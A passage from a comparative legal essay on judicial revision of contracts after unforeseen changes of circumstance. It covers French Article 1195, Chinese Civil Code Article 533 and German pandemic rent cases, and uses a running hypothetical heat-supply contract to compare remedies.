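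If the parties do not agree within a reasonable time, either may ask the judge to revise the contract or end it, on a date and conditions that the judge sets. The judge may revise the contract only if a party asks, and must stay within what the parties request. The article does not rank the two remedies, whereas German law puts adaptation first.

French judges already have some experience of changing what a party owes. They may reduce an excessive contractual penalty, for example, or give a debtor more time to pay. In a price dispute, they could follow a market index or appoint an expert.

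Pillet thought the text left too much open. He asked whether a judge could refuse a request for revision and end the contract instead, and whether a party could later ask another judge to revise the contract again. The text also does not settle whether a new price can apply from a date before the judgment. For the heat supplier, which sells 100,000 units a year, backdating a price of 150 euros to the request would be worth 5 million euros for every year the case lasted.

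### The judge as a deterrent

The government did not expect judges to revise many contracts. According to the official report, the article's role is preventive, because the risk that a judge will end or revise the contract should encourage the parties to negotiate. Houlié (2018) repeated this argument in Parliament when he defended the judge's power in *Amendement n° CL4*. He later told the joint committee that the favoured party might otherwise have no interest in negotiating.

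Scholars have called the design paradoxical because one party may request renegotiation but the other may refuse, and because the judge's new power works best when the parties don't need to use it.

The strength of the threat depends on what the favoured party stands to lose. Suppose the heat supplier asks for a new price, its customer refuses, and other suppliers charge 180 euros.

| Result in court (euros per unit) | Customer's extra cost | Supplier's margin |
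|---|---|---|
| Contract stands at 100 | 0 | −80 |
| Judge raises the price to 150 | +50 | −30 |
| Judge ends the contract and the customer buys elsewhere | +80 | 0 |

If the supplier has an even chance of winning, refusing to renegotiate will cost the customer an average of 25 euros a unit where the judge would revise the price, or 40 where the judge would end the contract. The customer should therefore be willing to offer a substantial price increase. This incentive weakens if courts rarely accept hardship claims, as it does under the CISG Advisory Council's Opinion 20.

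Delay puts pressure on the supplier instead, and it may accept a price well below 150 just to settle quickly.

### The Senate's attempt to limit the judge

When the ordinance came before Parliament for ratification, the Senate voted to remove the judge's power to revise a contract at one party's request. Its version would still have let the judge revise the contract if both parties asked, or terminate it at the request of one. Pillet complained that the judge would otherwise become almost a third party to the contract. He also doubted that the government had been entitled to create this power, since the 2015 law had referred to adaptation by the parties.

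Houlié's argument that requiring both parties' consent could block renegotiation altogether is overstated in the heat supplier's case. Under the Senate's version, the supplier could still have asked a judge to end the contract, which is the more expensive result for the customer.

His argument is stronger when the disadvantaged party needs the contract to continue. Michel Huard, who had invested in his petrol station and owed money to BP, would have gained little from threatening to end the contract, but a power to revise his purchase price could have helped him.

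The Senate twice removed courts' power to revise contracts, and the National Assembly restored it. In the joint committee on 14 March 2018, Pillet gave way because he expected judges hardly ever to use the power. He predicted that parties with legal advice would exclude the article. In the remaining cases, he expected the party favoured by the change in circumstances to answer a request for revision by asking for termination, and the hearings suggested that judges would prefer to terminate.

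The second part of this prediction is doubtful when prices have risen. The heat customer would rather pay 150 euros to its current supplier than 180 to another, so it has no reason to ask for termination unless the judge might set a price above 180.

Pillet abstained on the provision. Sébastien Huyghe, a Les Républicains deputy, said his group would vote against it because, in his view, what Parliament writes into law should mean something. The law of 20 April 2018 ratified the ordinance and left Article 1195 unchanged.

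Parliament did accept one exclusion that the Senate had proposed. Article 1195 does not apply to obligations arising from transactions in securities and financial contracts, which include shares, bonds, investment fund units, options and swaps. These transactions are excluded because they are speculative.

The exclusion also affects people who acquire a private company by buying its shares. CREDA (2023), a business law research centre, describes a dispute in which a company and an individual had agreed to sell their shares in a simplified joint-stock company, a common form for French businesses. The buyer tried to withdraw, claiming that an unforeseeable change had made the purchase excessively onerous. When the sellers relied on the exclusion, the buyer challenged it as a breach of equality before the law.

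On 15 March 2023 the Cour de cassation referred the question to the Conseil constitutionnel, which upheld the exclusion on 26 May. Pillet, by then a member of the Conseil, did not take part. The Cour de cassation's decision concerned only the constitutional question, so it gave lower courts no guidance on when a price rise makes performance excessively onerous.

### Accepting the risk in advance

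Because Article 1195 protects only a party that has not agreed to assume the risk, the parties can exclude it in their contract. The official report expressly confirms this, and the Aix-en-Provence court of appeal treated the article as a default rule in December 2021. The parties can also exclude only part of it. For example, the heat supplier might accept any increase in fuel prices up to 50 per cent, or agree to renegotiate but give up the right to ask a judge to revise the contract.

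If Pillet was right that well-advised parties would always exclude Article 1195, it will mainly serve people who signed without advice. René David's objection to the old rule would then apply to Article 1195 too, although the article at least helps small businesses that did not think about hardship when they signed.

Article 1171 limits the parties' freedom to contract out of Article 1195. Under Article 1171, a non-negotiable term in a standard-form contract has no effect if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties' rights and obligations. A large company that imposes a hardship waiver on all its small suppliers may therefore be unable to rely on it. Article 1171 does not apply to a waiver that two companies have negotiated individually.

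*Révision pour imprévision* (2020) summarises the argument of Rémy Libchaber, who goes further and would forbid parties to give up judicial revision. In his view, parties truly exclude imprévision only if they make a contract whose outcome is meant to depend on chance. Clauses that adjust the rule are valid, but a later event may be more serious than the parties provided for. He admits that his solution is somewhat perplexing, because it makes one part of the article mandatory and leaves another optional.

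A complete ban on excluding Article 1195 is hard to reconcile with its wording or with the parliamentary debates, where both sides assumed that the parties could exclude it. Libchaber's point about more serious events is easier to accept. A supplier that agrees to bear "fluctuations in fuel prices" has not obviously accepted the effects of a war that closes the only pipeline. A careful customer will ask for a clause that names such events.

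### Which claims have failed, and why

Article 1195 does not limit the types of contract it covers, but more specific rules take priority over it. In December 2019 the Versailles court of appeal refused to apply the article to a commercial lease, because the law on such leases has its own provisions on rent reviews and index clauses. In January 2020 the Douai court of appeal excluded fixed-price building contracts for a similar reason. According to the Conseil constitutionnel, some scholars would also exclude agricultural and residential leases, life annuities and assignments of copyright.

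These exceptions matter because leases and building contracts often run for years, during which circumstances can change. The Versailles court's reasoning is also open to question, because a rent review every three years keeps the rent in line with normal conditions but does not necessarily help a tenant whose business collapses between reviews.

On 25 November 2022, the Paris court of appeal applied the conditions of Article 1195 to a price shock. According to Gouache's *The conditions for implementing the contingency*, a law firm's account of the case, a distributor had agreed to supply AdBlue to a company with a truck fleet. AdBlue, which reduces the exhaust emissions of diesel engines, is made with urea, whose price depends partly on the price of gas. The distributor said the price of urea had risen by more than 300 per cent by October 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic,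 and by almost 600 per cent in February 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The distributor asked to end the contract.

The court accepted that the price increases were an unforeseeable change and that the distributor had not agreed to bear the risk. But the distributor failed to prove the remaining condition of Article 1195, that performance had become excessively onerous. It said it was selling at a loss but produced no accounts to support this, and the court refused to infer a loss from the price of urea.

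The court's decision was strict but sensible, because without the distributor's figures the court could not tell how much the rise in the price of urea had affected it. Suppose a distributor sells a product for 100 euros and has costs of 80. If urea accounts for 5 of those 80 euros, a 300 per cent rise in its price adds 15 euros to the distributor's costs and still leaves a profit of 5. If urea accounts for 50, the same rise adds 150 euros and the distributor loses 130 on every unit.

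The heat supplier could avoid this mistake by showing its production costs before and after the change, its losses on the contract, and any steps it had taken to reduce them. Giving the customer the same figures when asking for renegotiation would make the threat of a lawsuit more credible, and that threat is how the article is supposed to bring about an agreement.

The first reports of a more favourable approach to the recent price rises came in 2023. *Expected judicial application of the unforeseen circumstances mechanism* (April 2023), an article by the law firm Jeantet, reports that the Paris Commercial Court had confirmed that Article 1195 can apply, under certain conditions, to the surge in energy, raw material and transport costs. The ruling is important in principle, but it does not establish a general practice of rewriting prices.

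Judges appear to have revised few contracts under Article 1195. The claimants in the Versailles and Douai cases could not use the article, and the claimant in the AdBlue case could not prove its losses. These outcomes are consistent with Pillet's prediction that judicial revision would remain theoretical.

The small number of court revisions does not show that the article has had little effect. Revisions would also be rare if the article worked as a deterrent, because a customer that agrees to a higher price for fear of a judge's intervention never goes to judgment. They would be rare, too, if parties generally excluded the article by contract. Telling these explanations apart would require data on how often parties ask for renegotiation and what they agree on, which court decisions cannot provide.

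## Article 533 of the Chinese Civil Code

China's legislature refused in 1999 to give judges the power to revise contracts, but the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, introduced it ten years later. The rule, which Chinese lawyers call change of circumstances, has been in Article 533 of the Civil Code since 1 January 2021. French courts refused to revise contracts for 140 years before the legislature gave them the power. Chinese judges have set new prices, rents and deadlines in several reported cases, which French judges have rarely done under Article 1195.

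### A rule the legislature dropped

Early Chinese contract statutes helped a party only when it could not perform. *中国民法典における事情変更の法理の課題（二・完）* (Jiang, 2022) quotes the Economic Contract Law of 1981, which let a contract be changed or ended if force majeure, or an unavoidable outside cause that was not a party's fault, had made performance impossible. A supplier facing ruinous costs could not use this provision, so courts sometimes relied on the general principle of fairness. *Retaining Contractual Equilibrium through the Doctrine of Change of Circumstances* (Ding, 2023) traces this practice to the Supreme People's Court's 1992 reply in a dispute over gas-meter parts. The Supreme People's Court confirmed the approach in 1993 and during the SARS epidemic of 2003.

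The draft of the 1999 Contract Law included a clause on change of circumstances, but lawmakers dropped it on the eve of the vote, according to Han Qiang's *情势变更原则的类型化研究* (2010). Han describes the doctrine as abstract, lacking clear standards and very easy to abuse, which may explain why lawmakers dropped the clause.

The Supreme People's Court issues general interpretations of statutes as well as deciding cases. On 24 April 2009, during the financial crisis, it brought the rule back through Article 26 of its second interpretation of the Contract Law, which allowed a court to modify or terminate a contract after a significant and unforeseeable change. Jones Day's *China's Supreme People's Court Issues Clarification and Interpretation of the Contract Law* (2010) compares the rule to English frustration. The comparison is only partly right, because an English court cannot modify a contract.

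Three days later the court restricted its own rule by telling judges to apply Article 26 with great caution and to put cases through a review procedure first. Its July 2009 guidance on disputes arising from the crisis repeated that judges had to follow this procedure strictly (China Law & Practice, *Guiding Opinion on Several Issues Concerning the Trial of Civil and Commercial*, 2009).

### What the Civil Code changed

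| | Article 26 (2009) | Article 533 (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| What must change | Objective circumstances | A fundamental condition on which the parties made the contract |
| Force majeure events | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Effect on the contract | Performance is obviously unfair, or the contract cannot achieve its purpose | Performance is obviously unfair |
| Talks | Not mentioned | The disadvantaged party may renegotiate |
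| Who decides | A court | A court or an arbitral tribunal |

Under both articles, the change must occur after the parties make the contract, must have been unforeseeable at that time, and must go beyond commercial risk. If the parties cannot agree within a reasonable time, Article 533 lets them ask for modification or termination, and the court or tribunal decides according to fairness and the facts of the case.

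The exclusion of force majeure had been a mistake, because the same event can prevent the performance of one contract and only make another more expensive to perform. Han (2016) gives the example of SARS, which stopped the performance of many contracts. The Supreme People's Court never clearly said whether the epidemic was force majeure or a change of circumstances. Qiao Liu, in a chapter of *The Making of the Chinese Civil Code* (2023), argues that judges should look at how the event affected the particular contract rather than rely on the type of event.

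The Supreme People's Court itself ignored the exclusion in one case. A Chengdu company had won a bid for the right to dig sand at four points in Poyang Lake between 10 May and 31 December 2006. From August the lake was at its lowest level in 36 years, and the company stopped work because it could hardly get the sand out. The authority's announcement had described the normal water level at those points from May to October, and the court held that the parties had relied on it when they agreed the licence fee. It reduced the fee in line with what the company had gained from the sand. The drop in water level looks like a natural event of the kind Article 26 excluded, but without the reduction the company would have paid in full for sand it could not carry away.

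The new wording about a "fundamental condition" brings Chinese law closer to the German doctrine of the basis of the transaction. Ding reads this wording as referring to assumptions that both parties shared. Two disputes about private teaching illustrate the difference this makes. In July 2021 the government banned the teaching of academic subjects to preschool children outside the ordinary school system. A business in Henan had taken a two-year franchise to provide such teaching under the "Little Newton" brand. The provincial high court released the business from the contract in 2022 because both parties had assumed that the teaching would remain legal. The high court in Xinjiang refused relief in a lease dispute in 2023 because the landlord and tenant had not shared an assumption that the premises would be sublet to teaching companies.

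The code also stopped applying the doctrine to contracts that have lost their purpose. A party can end such a contract by notice under Article 563, without asking a judge. The two rules can still overlap when performance has lost so much value that continuing would be both unfair and pointless.

### Which price changes count

Courts take much of their test for commercial risk from the July 2009 guidance, which defines it as risk inherent in a particular business. Judges usually treat changes in property prices, rents and commodity prices as commercial risk. They also consider the type of transaction, the state of the market, how large and foreseeable the change was, and whether the party could have prevented its effects. A property developer in Guangdong could not rely on new government restrictions because an expert should have foreseen them. Another developer failed because it had not paid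 for its land in 2004, three years before the government changed the plans for the site. The change would not have affected its performance if it had paid on time.

Liu thinks "commercial risk" should mean only the normal risk of the contract in question. On that view, a price rise is not automatically a commercial risk. This is sensible, but it makes results hard to predict, as two disputes over land and buildings show.

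In May 2006 a woman named Shao agreed to sell a property to a buyer named An. Her mortgage prevented her from repaying the bank early, so An was to rent the property for four years and buy it on 1 July 2010 for 608,000 yuan. By then it was worth 2,548,555 yuan and Shao refused to sell. When An sued, Shao relied on change of circumstances. The Supreme People's Court rejected this in 2017. It reasoned that the increase might have exceeded what the parties expected, but they had intended a sale from the start and had postponed it only because of Shao's mortgage, so she bore the risk that the price would rise.

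The second dispute concerned farmland near Botou, in Hebei province. In 2002 a village committee granted a farmer, Tang Peide, the use of land for 25 years at 175 yuan a year per mou, a unit of about 670 square metres. The state abolished the agricultural tax in 2004, and from 2007 it paid farmers subsidies that eventually exceeded Tang's fee. By 2016 the market price for such land was 650 yuan. The intermediate court in Cangzhou held that the change of policy was a change of circumstances and ordered Tang to pay 650 yuan from 2017.

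| | Shao's property | Tang's farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed price (yuan) | 608,000 | 175 per mou a year |
| Later market price (yuan) | 2,548,555 | 650 per mou a year |
| Later price as a multiple of the agreed one | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Main cause | Property market | Abolition of a tax, new subsidies |
| Result | No relief for the seller | Fee raised to 650 |

Neither Shao nor the village had higher costs, and the court granted no relief for the larger of the two increases. The courts distinguished the cases by the cause of the increase and by what the parties had agreed about risk. But the village had also agreed to a fixed price for a long period, and a German court might have compared it with the landowners who failed to get their mining rent raised after sixty years.

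Ding defends decisions like the one in Botou by arguing that the subsidies in effect paid the farmer's fee, turning a paid contract into a free one. That justifies some increase in the fee, but not obviously an increase to the full market price, which gave the village the entire gain from the new policy and left Tang no benefit from having fixed his fee. Other courts have treated the market price only as a guide.

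A decision from Mulan County, Heilongjiang, is harder to defend. In 2006 Xu transferred the use of 50 mou of land to Wang for 21 years for 63,000 yuan, or 60 yuan per mou a year. The contract expressly gave Wang any government subsidies, which later rose to 79.53 yuan per mou a year. After the fee, he gained 19.53 yuan per mou, or less than 1,000 yuan a year for the whole plot. The court ended the contract, although the parties had arguably dealt with this risk by agreeing who would receive the subsidies.

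### The interpretation of December 2023

The 2009 interpretation lapsed when the Civil Code took effect. CMS's *Supreme People's Court Interpretation on General Provisions of the Contract Part* reports that courts often continued to use parts of the old interpretations. On 4 December 2023, the Supreme People's Court issued a 69-article replacement, which China Justice Observer's *SPC Releases Judicial Interpretation on Contract Law* (2024) summarises. Article 32 of the new interpretation deals with change of circumstances.

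Under its first paragraph, a price movement can meet the test if it results from a policy change, an abnormal change in supply and demand, or a similar cause. The parties must have been unable to foresee the movement, and it must go beyond commercial risk and make continued performance obviously unfair. The paragraph excludes contracts for actively traded commodities whose prices have long fluctuated considerably, and for risky financial products such as shares and futures.

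The exception for commodities goes further than the UNIDROIT Principles. In the UNIDROIT example, the crude oil supplier loses because the war was foreseeable. Under Article 32, the supplier would probably lose even if nobody could have foreseen the war, because oil is a volatile commodity.

The heat supplier described earlier is in a less certain position. If a war closes its gas pipeline, the supply of gas has clearly changed abnormally. The customer could invoke the exception because gas prices have always been volatile, but the exception fits more naturally when one party sells the commodity to the other. Here the parties agreed on a price for heat, which is not traded on an exchange. Extending the exception to every contract that depends on fuel would exclude many claims that the first part of the paragraph seems meant to allow.

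### Modify or terminate?

Under the second paragraph of Article 32, the court may not terminate the contract if the parties ask for modification. If one party asks for modification and the other for termination, the court decides which is fairer. A heat supplier that asked only for a higher price would therefore risk losing the contract only if its customer asked to end it.

There is no express rule for cases where the claimant wants only termination and the other party wants the contract left as it is. Before the Civil Code, a court in Binzhou, Shandong, modified a lease even though the landlord insisted on termination. The landlord had let a warehouse of nearly 43,000 square metres for twenty years in 2003. By 2014 the land-use tax had risen from 2 yuan a square metre to 12, which on that area would have meant a rise from about 86,000 yuan a year to 515,000. Ding gives the rent as 250,000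 yuan a month but also reports that the tax exceeded it, which suggests that 250,000 was the annual figure. In 2016 the court refused termination and modified the contract on its own initiative, because it thought this better for the stability of transactions. A French judge, who has to stay within the parties' requests, could not have done so.

Chinese courts choose the new terms according to what has gone wrong. When performance has become too hard, they try to reduce the difficulty. In 2011 a buyer in Shanghai failed to get a mortgage of 3.54 million yuan because the government had tightened its lending policy, and the court gave him three more months from the judgment to pay. When a party receives less than it bargained for, the court estimates a fair price for what that party received.

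The high court of Henan used the second approach in a case about a building on Drum Tower Square in Kaifeng. The tenant had leased it for business from 2010 to 2015, but the city's public works closed the main entrance from April 2012 to October 2013. The court cut the rent for that period to 20 per cent of the agreed amount, so the landlord lost four-fifths of the rent because of a closure it had not caused. The fair division that the German steam judgment required might have been less one-sided, depending on how much trade the tenant had kept.

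There are limits to how a contract can be modified. In a dispute from Guangzhou, a new regulation allowed only licensed companies to manufacture a herbal extract that one party had promised to supply. The supplier had no licence and offered to bring in a company that did. The other party objected, and the court agreed that substituting a third party would change the nature of the obligation.

Article 32 also requires the judgment to state when the modification or termination takes effect. In setting that date, the court must consider when the circumstances changed, the parties' renegotiation and the losses each remedy would cause them. The date matters a great deal in a long case, and Article 1195 leaves it open.

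### Clauses that exclude Article 533

The last paragraph of Article 32 voids any advance agreement to exclude Article 533, so a Chinese customer with strong bargaining power cannot require its suppliers to give up the protection. French parties, by contrast, may contract out of Article 1195.

*论排除情事变更适用之特约的法律效力*, a Chinese article on clauses that exclude the doctrine of changed circumstances, argues that they should in principle be valid because the doctrine fills gaps in what the parties agreed and was never meant to restrict what they may agree. Its best argument concerns clauses that allocate a particular risk, which courts respect. If a heat supplier accepts "any rise in fuel prices, whatever the cause", the clause has nearly the same effect for that contract as excluding Article 533, even without mentioning it. The two kinds of clause differ in degree, so a rule that upholds one and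 always strikes down the other will produce arbitrary results near the boundary.

The paper instead proposes testing exclusions under the ordinary rules on public policy and gross unfairness, with different standards for commercial and other contracts. Under this proposal, an exclusion also would not cover a change far beyond anything the parties had imagined, because they never agreed about such a change. This seems better for two companies with lawyers, but a flat prohibition is easier to apply and protects a small business that could not afford to litigate whether its waiver was fair.

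### Do talks come first, and how often do claims succeed?

Under Article 533, the disadvantaged party "may re-negotiate" with the other. Ding takes this to require talks before a lawsuit, and reports that the drafters drew on Article 6.2.3 of the UNIDROIT Principles. The sentence on going to court supports her reading, because it applies when the parties have failed to agree within a reasonable time. But "may" is an unusual way to state a requirement, and the article sets no penalty for a party that goes straight to court or for one that ignores a request to renegotiate.

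The 2023 interpretation suggests a milder consequence for a party that made no serious effort to renegotiate. The court must consider the renegotiation when it chooses between modification and termination, so that party could end up with the remedy it did not want. This would resemble the lesser duty that Hijma proposes for Dutch law. It is still unclear whether Chinese courts go further and dismiss a claim because the claimant never asked for talks. Ding examined 5,391 decisions from 2009 to April 2023 and reports no finding on this point. Article 26, which did not mention talks, applied for most of that period, and Article 533 was in force only for the last 28 months.

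Ding's study also does not give a success rate. Only 163 of the decisions came from the Supreme People's Court or the provincial high courts. Ding chose her examples to illustrate how judges reason and favoured decisions from those higher courts, so the successful claims among them cannot show how an ordinary claimant would fare.

Liu reports that Chinese courts have applied force majeure ten times more often than change of circumstances. This suggests that adaptation is fairly unusual, although it doesn't measure how often parties failed when they invoked either doctrine. Liu attributes the difference to judges stretching the idea of a party that "cannot perform". In many COVID-19 cases, they treated a mere failure to perform as an inability to do so and excused the party from liability. This spares a tenant or supplier from paying damages, but a court can adjust the price only under change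 of circumstances.

Liu would like courts to apply the change-of-circumstances doctrine more widely and sees signs of a move in that direction in the Supreme People's Court's guidance on COVID-19. In April and May 2020 the court told judges to consider changing the price, timing or method of performance in sales, leases, training contracts and personal loans. In January 2023, as life returned to normal, it warned again that parties must not abuse the doctrine to escape their contracts.

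## German shop rents in the pandemic: should a court rewrite the contract or end it?

During the pandemic, China's highest court told judges to consider adjusting rents. German judges had to decide whether to do so after state governments ordered shops to close in March 2020. Many retailers withheld their April rent, and the courts of appeal reached different conclusions in the lawsuits that followed. JD Supra (2022), a legal news site, compares two cases involving the clothing chain KiK. The Karlsruhe court held that the tenant in principle bore the risk of a closure order, while the Dresden court cut the rent by half. The Bundesgerichtshof adopted neither approach when it decided the Dresden case on 12 January 2022.

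### A closed shop and half the rent

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil XII ZR 8/21* (2022) concerned a shop in Saxony where KiK sold textiles and everyday goods. Under a lease signed in September 2013, KiK rented the building and parking spaces for 7,854 euros a month. Government orders closed the shop from 19 March to 19 April 2020, and KiK paid nothing for April. It believed it owed no rent for the days the shop was closed, so it counted what it had already paid for late March towards the rent for the rest of April.

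The landlord sued and won the full month's rent at first instance. The Dresden court of appeal halved the rent for the days of closure because neither party had caused or foreseen the pandemic. The shop was closed for 19 days in April, so KiK owed 5,366.90 euros for that month. It had overpaid 1,646.81 euros for 13 days of closure in March, which left 3,720.09 euros to pay. Other courts also halved the rent. The Augsburg regional court did so for periods of complete closure but required full rent once the shop could reopen under restrictions (LG Augsburg, *Gewerberaummiete während der Corona-Pandemie*, 2021).

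The Bundesgerichtshof accepted much of the Dresden reasoning. The premises had no defect, since the order was aimed at contact between customers and had nothing to do with the building's condition or location. The landlord had also performed, because KiK still had the use of the rooms. A clause in the lease ruled out rent reductions after "floods or other catastrophes", but the court read it as covering only claims about defects.

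A business tenant normally bears the risk that its shop will not make money, even if a new law is the reason. The court thought the closures went beyond that risk. They came from a general crisis for which neither party was responsible, so neither should bear the risk alone.

It did not follow that the rent had to fall. Under section 313, it must also be unreasonable to hold the tenant to the contract, and the Dresden court had not examined this properly. It should have considered:

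- how much turnover the tenant lost at that particular shop, leaving aside the turnover of the wider group
- what the tenant did, or could have done, to reduce its losses
- state aid, except loans, which the tenant has to repay
- payments from business closure insurance
- the landlord's interests.

The tenant does not have to be close to insolvency, but it must prove its losses and its efforts to limit them. If it says it received no state aid, it must show that it tried to get some and failed. Otherwise the court treats it as if it had received the aid. A landlord who claims that the pandemic did not cause the losses must prove it.

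The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to the Dresden court. It noted that KiK had paid all its other rents in 2020, which raised the question of whether paying for April had been unreasonable. That is a fair question, but asking it could encourage tenants to withhold more rent than they need to.

### Later decisions

In *Fehlen eines vorgeschriebenen Fettabscheiders als anfänglicher Mangel* (2025), the OLG München, a court of appeal, ordered a restaurant tenant to pay its full rent arrears because state aid had covered all or most of the rent. The title refers to a separate argument about a missing grease trap. The tenant had leased the restaurant, in Tegernsee, for ten years from January 2019 at 13,090 euros a month including tax. It fell behind with the rent between spring 2020 and June 2021 and asked for a reduction. The court's order of 31 July 2025 required it to pay 65,238.87 euros.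 The tenant had assigned some of the aid to its other restaurant in its accounts, but the court rejected that allocation because the tenant had applied for the money to pay this particular rent.

Tenants who signed after the pandemic began had a weaker case. The estate agents' association IVD Süd (2023) explains that holding a party to its contract can be unreasonable because the party could not have allowed for later events when it signed. A party that took on a lease or agreed new rent terms in an amendment during the pandemic could have allowed for them.

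Courts have also rejected claims based on the war in Ukraine. *No claim to rent adjustment due to war in Ukraine*, an account by the law firm MTH Partner, describes a commercial tenant that halved its own rent. On 16 April 2024, the Cologne Regional Court ordered the tenant to pay 144,767.32 euros in arrears.

The facts of Koblenz Regional Court judgment 14 O 278/24 are uncertain because the law firm MTR Legal has published two conflicting accounts of it. *Contractual Regulations during the Corona and Ukraine Crisis Unchanged* dates the judgment to 24 March 2025 and describes a shop tenant who wanted a lower rent because sales had fallen and running costs had risen. *Contract law* dates it to 11 December 2024 and describes a land sale.

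In the land-sale version, the buyer paid 226,440 euros under a contract of April 2020 and promised to build a commercial building within three years. He built nothing, and the seller withdrew in February 2024. The buyer blamed the pandemic and the war. The court held that the pandemic was already apparent when he signed, and that weak demand and higher interest rates after the invasion were ordinary business risks. This version is probably the accurate one, since it gives the price, the deadline and the withdrawal date, while the other gives hardly any facts. If so, the judgment is not about rent. In both versions, the court refused to adapt the contract.

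### Half of what?

The idea of an equal split predates the Dresden court's decision. Schmidt (2022), in *Risikotragung bei Großkatastrophen*, traces it to Kegel's opinion for the jurists' congress of 1953. Kegel called for the parties to share losses from natural disasters and state intervention but, as Schmidt points out, left the details unclear.

The Bundesgerichtshof later split losses in half in some cases. A German brewery had promised beer to an Iranian importer to settle a dispute over an earlier, defective delivery. After Iran banned alcohol, the court ordered the brewery to pay the importer half the profit he would have made. In another case, a trip to Prague was cancelled because of the Chernobyl accident, and the court let the tour operator recover half of its hotel cancellation costs from the traveller.

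An equal split is appealing when neither side is to blame, and some scholars see no other standard for a danger that threatens everyone. It is also easy to apply, since a court needs only the rent and the number of closed days. Critics of the 2022 judgment complained that it gave courts too little guidance, and one predicted endless new disputes. The KiK case supports their criticism. The Dresden court had reduced the rent by about 4,134 euros in total, and after three rounds in court the parties still had to argue about turnover and state aid.

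Schmidt objects that people who call for "sharing the risk" may mean two different things. His example is an old teaching case in which someone rents a window seat to watch a coronation procession that is then cancelled. German lawyers agree that the customer need not pay. Counting only the exchange of rent for a seat, the owner bears the whole loss, but the customer also loses the spectacle and perhaps the cost of a train ticket. Each side bears its own losses, which Schmidt regards as a kind of equal sharing that ordinary contract law already provides. Halving the price is a different kind of sharing, because it makes the customer pay for a useless seat.

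To illustrate the difference, suppose a shop normally earns 12,000 euros a month before rent and pays 8,000 in rent, leaving the tenant 4,000. The shop then closes for a month and earns nothing.

| Rent for the closed month (euros, invented) | Landlord's loss against a normal month | Tenant's loss against a normal month |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 (full) | 0 | 12,000 |
| 4,000 (half) | 4,000 | 8,000 |
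| 2,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 0 | 8,000 | 4,000 |

If the rent is halved, the tenant loses twice as much as the landlord. They would lose the same amount at a rent of 2,000 euros here, but that figure would be different for a more profitable shop.

Schmidt does not want courts to equalise the losses either, because the landlord would then be paying for the tenant's lost sales, which he considers a task for public compensation schemes. He would first ask whether the landlord had made the tenant's purpose its own. He thinks this is usually the case if the landlord knew of the planned business, because the rent then typically reflects the earnings expected there. If so, he would reduce the rent in line with the lost usefulness of the premises, to zero if they are useless and to half only if they have lost half their usefulness.

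He also doubts that a general catastrophe needs a special rule. It makes no difference to two contracting parties whether an event affects only them or hundreds of thousands of others. In May 2022 the Bundesgerichtshof required a gym to refund all the fees it had collected for the period it was closed, although the gym was as much a victim of the pandemic as any shop. When businesses write clauses for such events, they usually suspend or adjust what each side owes rather than divide the losses.

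This argument against treating half the rent as the neutral answer is convincing, but it is less so as a case for zero rent, which in the example moves two-thirds of the loss to the landlord. As Schmidt acknowledges, closed premises usually keep some value, since the tenant can use them for storage or online sales and keeps the location for when business improves. Measuring that value requires much the same inquiry as applying the Bundesgerichtshof's list of factors. A presumption that the rent falls by half, which either party could rebut, would have saved much of this effort, but the 2022 judgment rules it out.

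Schmidt also criticises how the court treats state aid. If the state gives a tenant 4,000 euros to replace lost profit, and a court therefore raises the rent it owes by the same amount, the landlord gets the money. This objection is weaker in the Munich case, where the tenant had applied for the aid specifically to pay its rent.

### Adaptation first, a free choice, or termination

Neither KiK nor its landlord wanted to end the lease, so the courts had to decide only how much rent was due. In other disputes, a court must also decide whether the contract should continue. The old *clausula* usually released the party from its promise, but Kegel found that its supporters sometimes used it to reduce a debt or increase a claim instead. He cites an opinion from the Helmstedt law faculty that favoured a higher purchase price after production costs had risen.

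Modern hardship rules differ on whether a court should try to adapt a contract before ending it. German law puts adaptation first, while the UNIDROIT Principles and French law do not rank the two remedies. Chinese courts choose between them when the parties ask for different remedies. The CISG Advisory Council would not allow a court to adapt or end the contract.

In Italian law, the default remedy is termination. Article 1467 of the civil code covers contracts that the parties perform continuously, at intervals or at a later date. If extraordinary and unforeseeable events make one party's performance excessively onerous, that party may ask the court to terminate the contract, unless the extra burden falls within the contract's normal risk. The other party can prevent termination by offering to change the terms fairly.

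The disadvantaged party therefore cannot demand a new price under this article. It can only threaten to end the contract, and the other side decides whether to preserve it by making an offer. The judge checks whether that offer is fair.

This suits a supplier that would be glad to leave, but not a shop tenant in KiK's position. Even if a court accepted that paying the same rent as before had become "excessively onerous", the tenant would have to put its whole lease at risk to get relief for 32 days of closure. Schmidt observes that commercial tenants in the pandemic typically wanted to stay and wait for business to recover. Adaptation is therefore the better starting point for a temporary problem.

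A court can also adapt a term other than the price, such as the date. Schmidt describes a couple who had hired rooms for a wedding party that the authorities then prohibited. The regional court in Essen awarded them half their money back. The Bundesgerichtshof held instead that they could ask for a new date, and since they did not want one, they had to pay in full.

### Four outcomes for the heat supplier

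The heat supplier described earlier agreed to a price of 100 euros a unit, and its cost has risen from 80 euros to 180. The table shows who bears that 100-euro increase under each outcome. It assumes the customer can buy heat elsewhere for 180 euros, and it counts the supplier's lost profit of 20 euros as part of the supplier's share.

| Outcome (euros per unit) | Customer pays | Supplier's margin | Supplier bears | Customer bears |
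|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce the contract as written | 100 | −80 | 100 | 0 |
| Terminate | 180 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Split the increase equally | 150 | −30 | 50 | 50 |
| Restore the old margin | 200 | +20 | 0 | 100 |

At 100,000 units a year, the increase comes to 60 million euros over the remaining six years. The supplier bears all of it if the contract is enforced. If the contract is terminated, the customer bears 48 million, which is 18 million more than under an equal split.

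Termination puts four-fifths of the increase on the customer, who did nothing to cause it, though it may look like the more cautious remedy because the judge writes no new terms. Restoring the old margin is even harder to defend here, because the customer would pay 20 euros a unit more than the heat costs elsewhere.

### What a judge can know

Horn objected to adaptation because a court knows much less about a business than the parties do. The pandemic cases suggest that this matters less when the hardship is already over. By January 2022, KiK's shop had long been open again, its losses were in its accounts, and the court could apply the burden of proof if a figure was missing.

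The heat supply contract still has six years to run, so a judge would have to predict fuel prices. If the court set the price at 150 euros a unit and the cost fell back to 80 a year later, the supplier would earn 70 euros a unit, three and a half times its original margin. A judge could avoid this by limiting the increase to a fixed period or linking it to the cost of fuel, but each added term would involve the court more in running the business.

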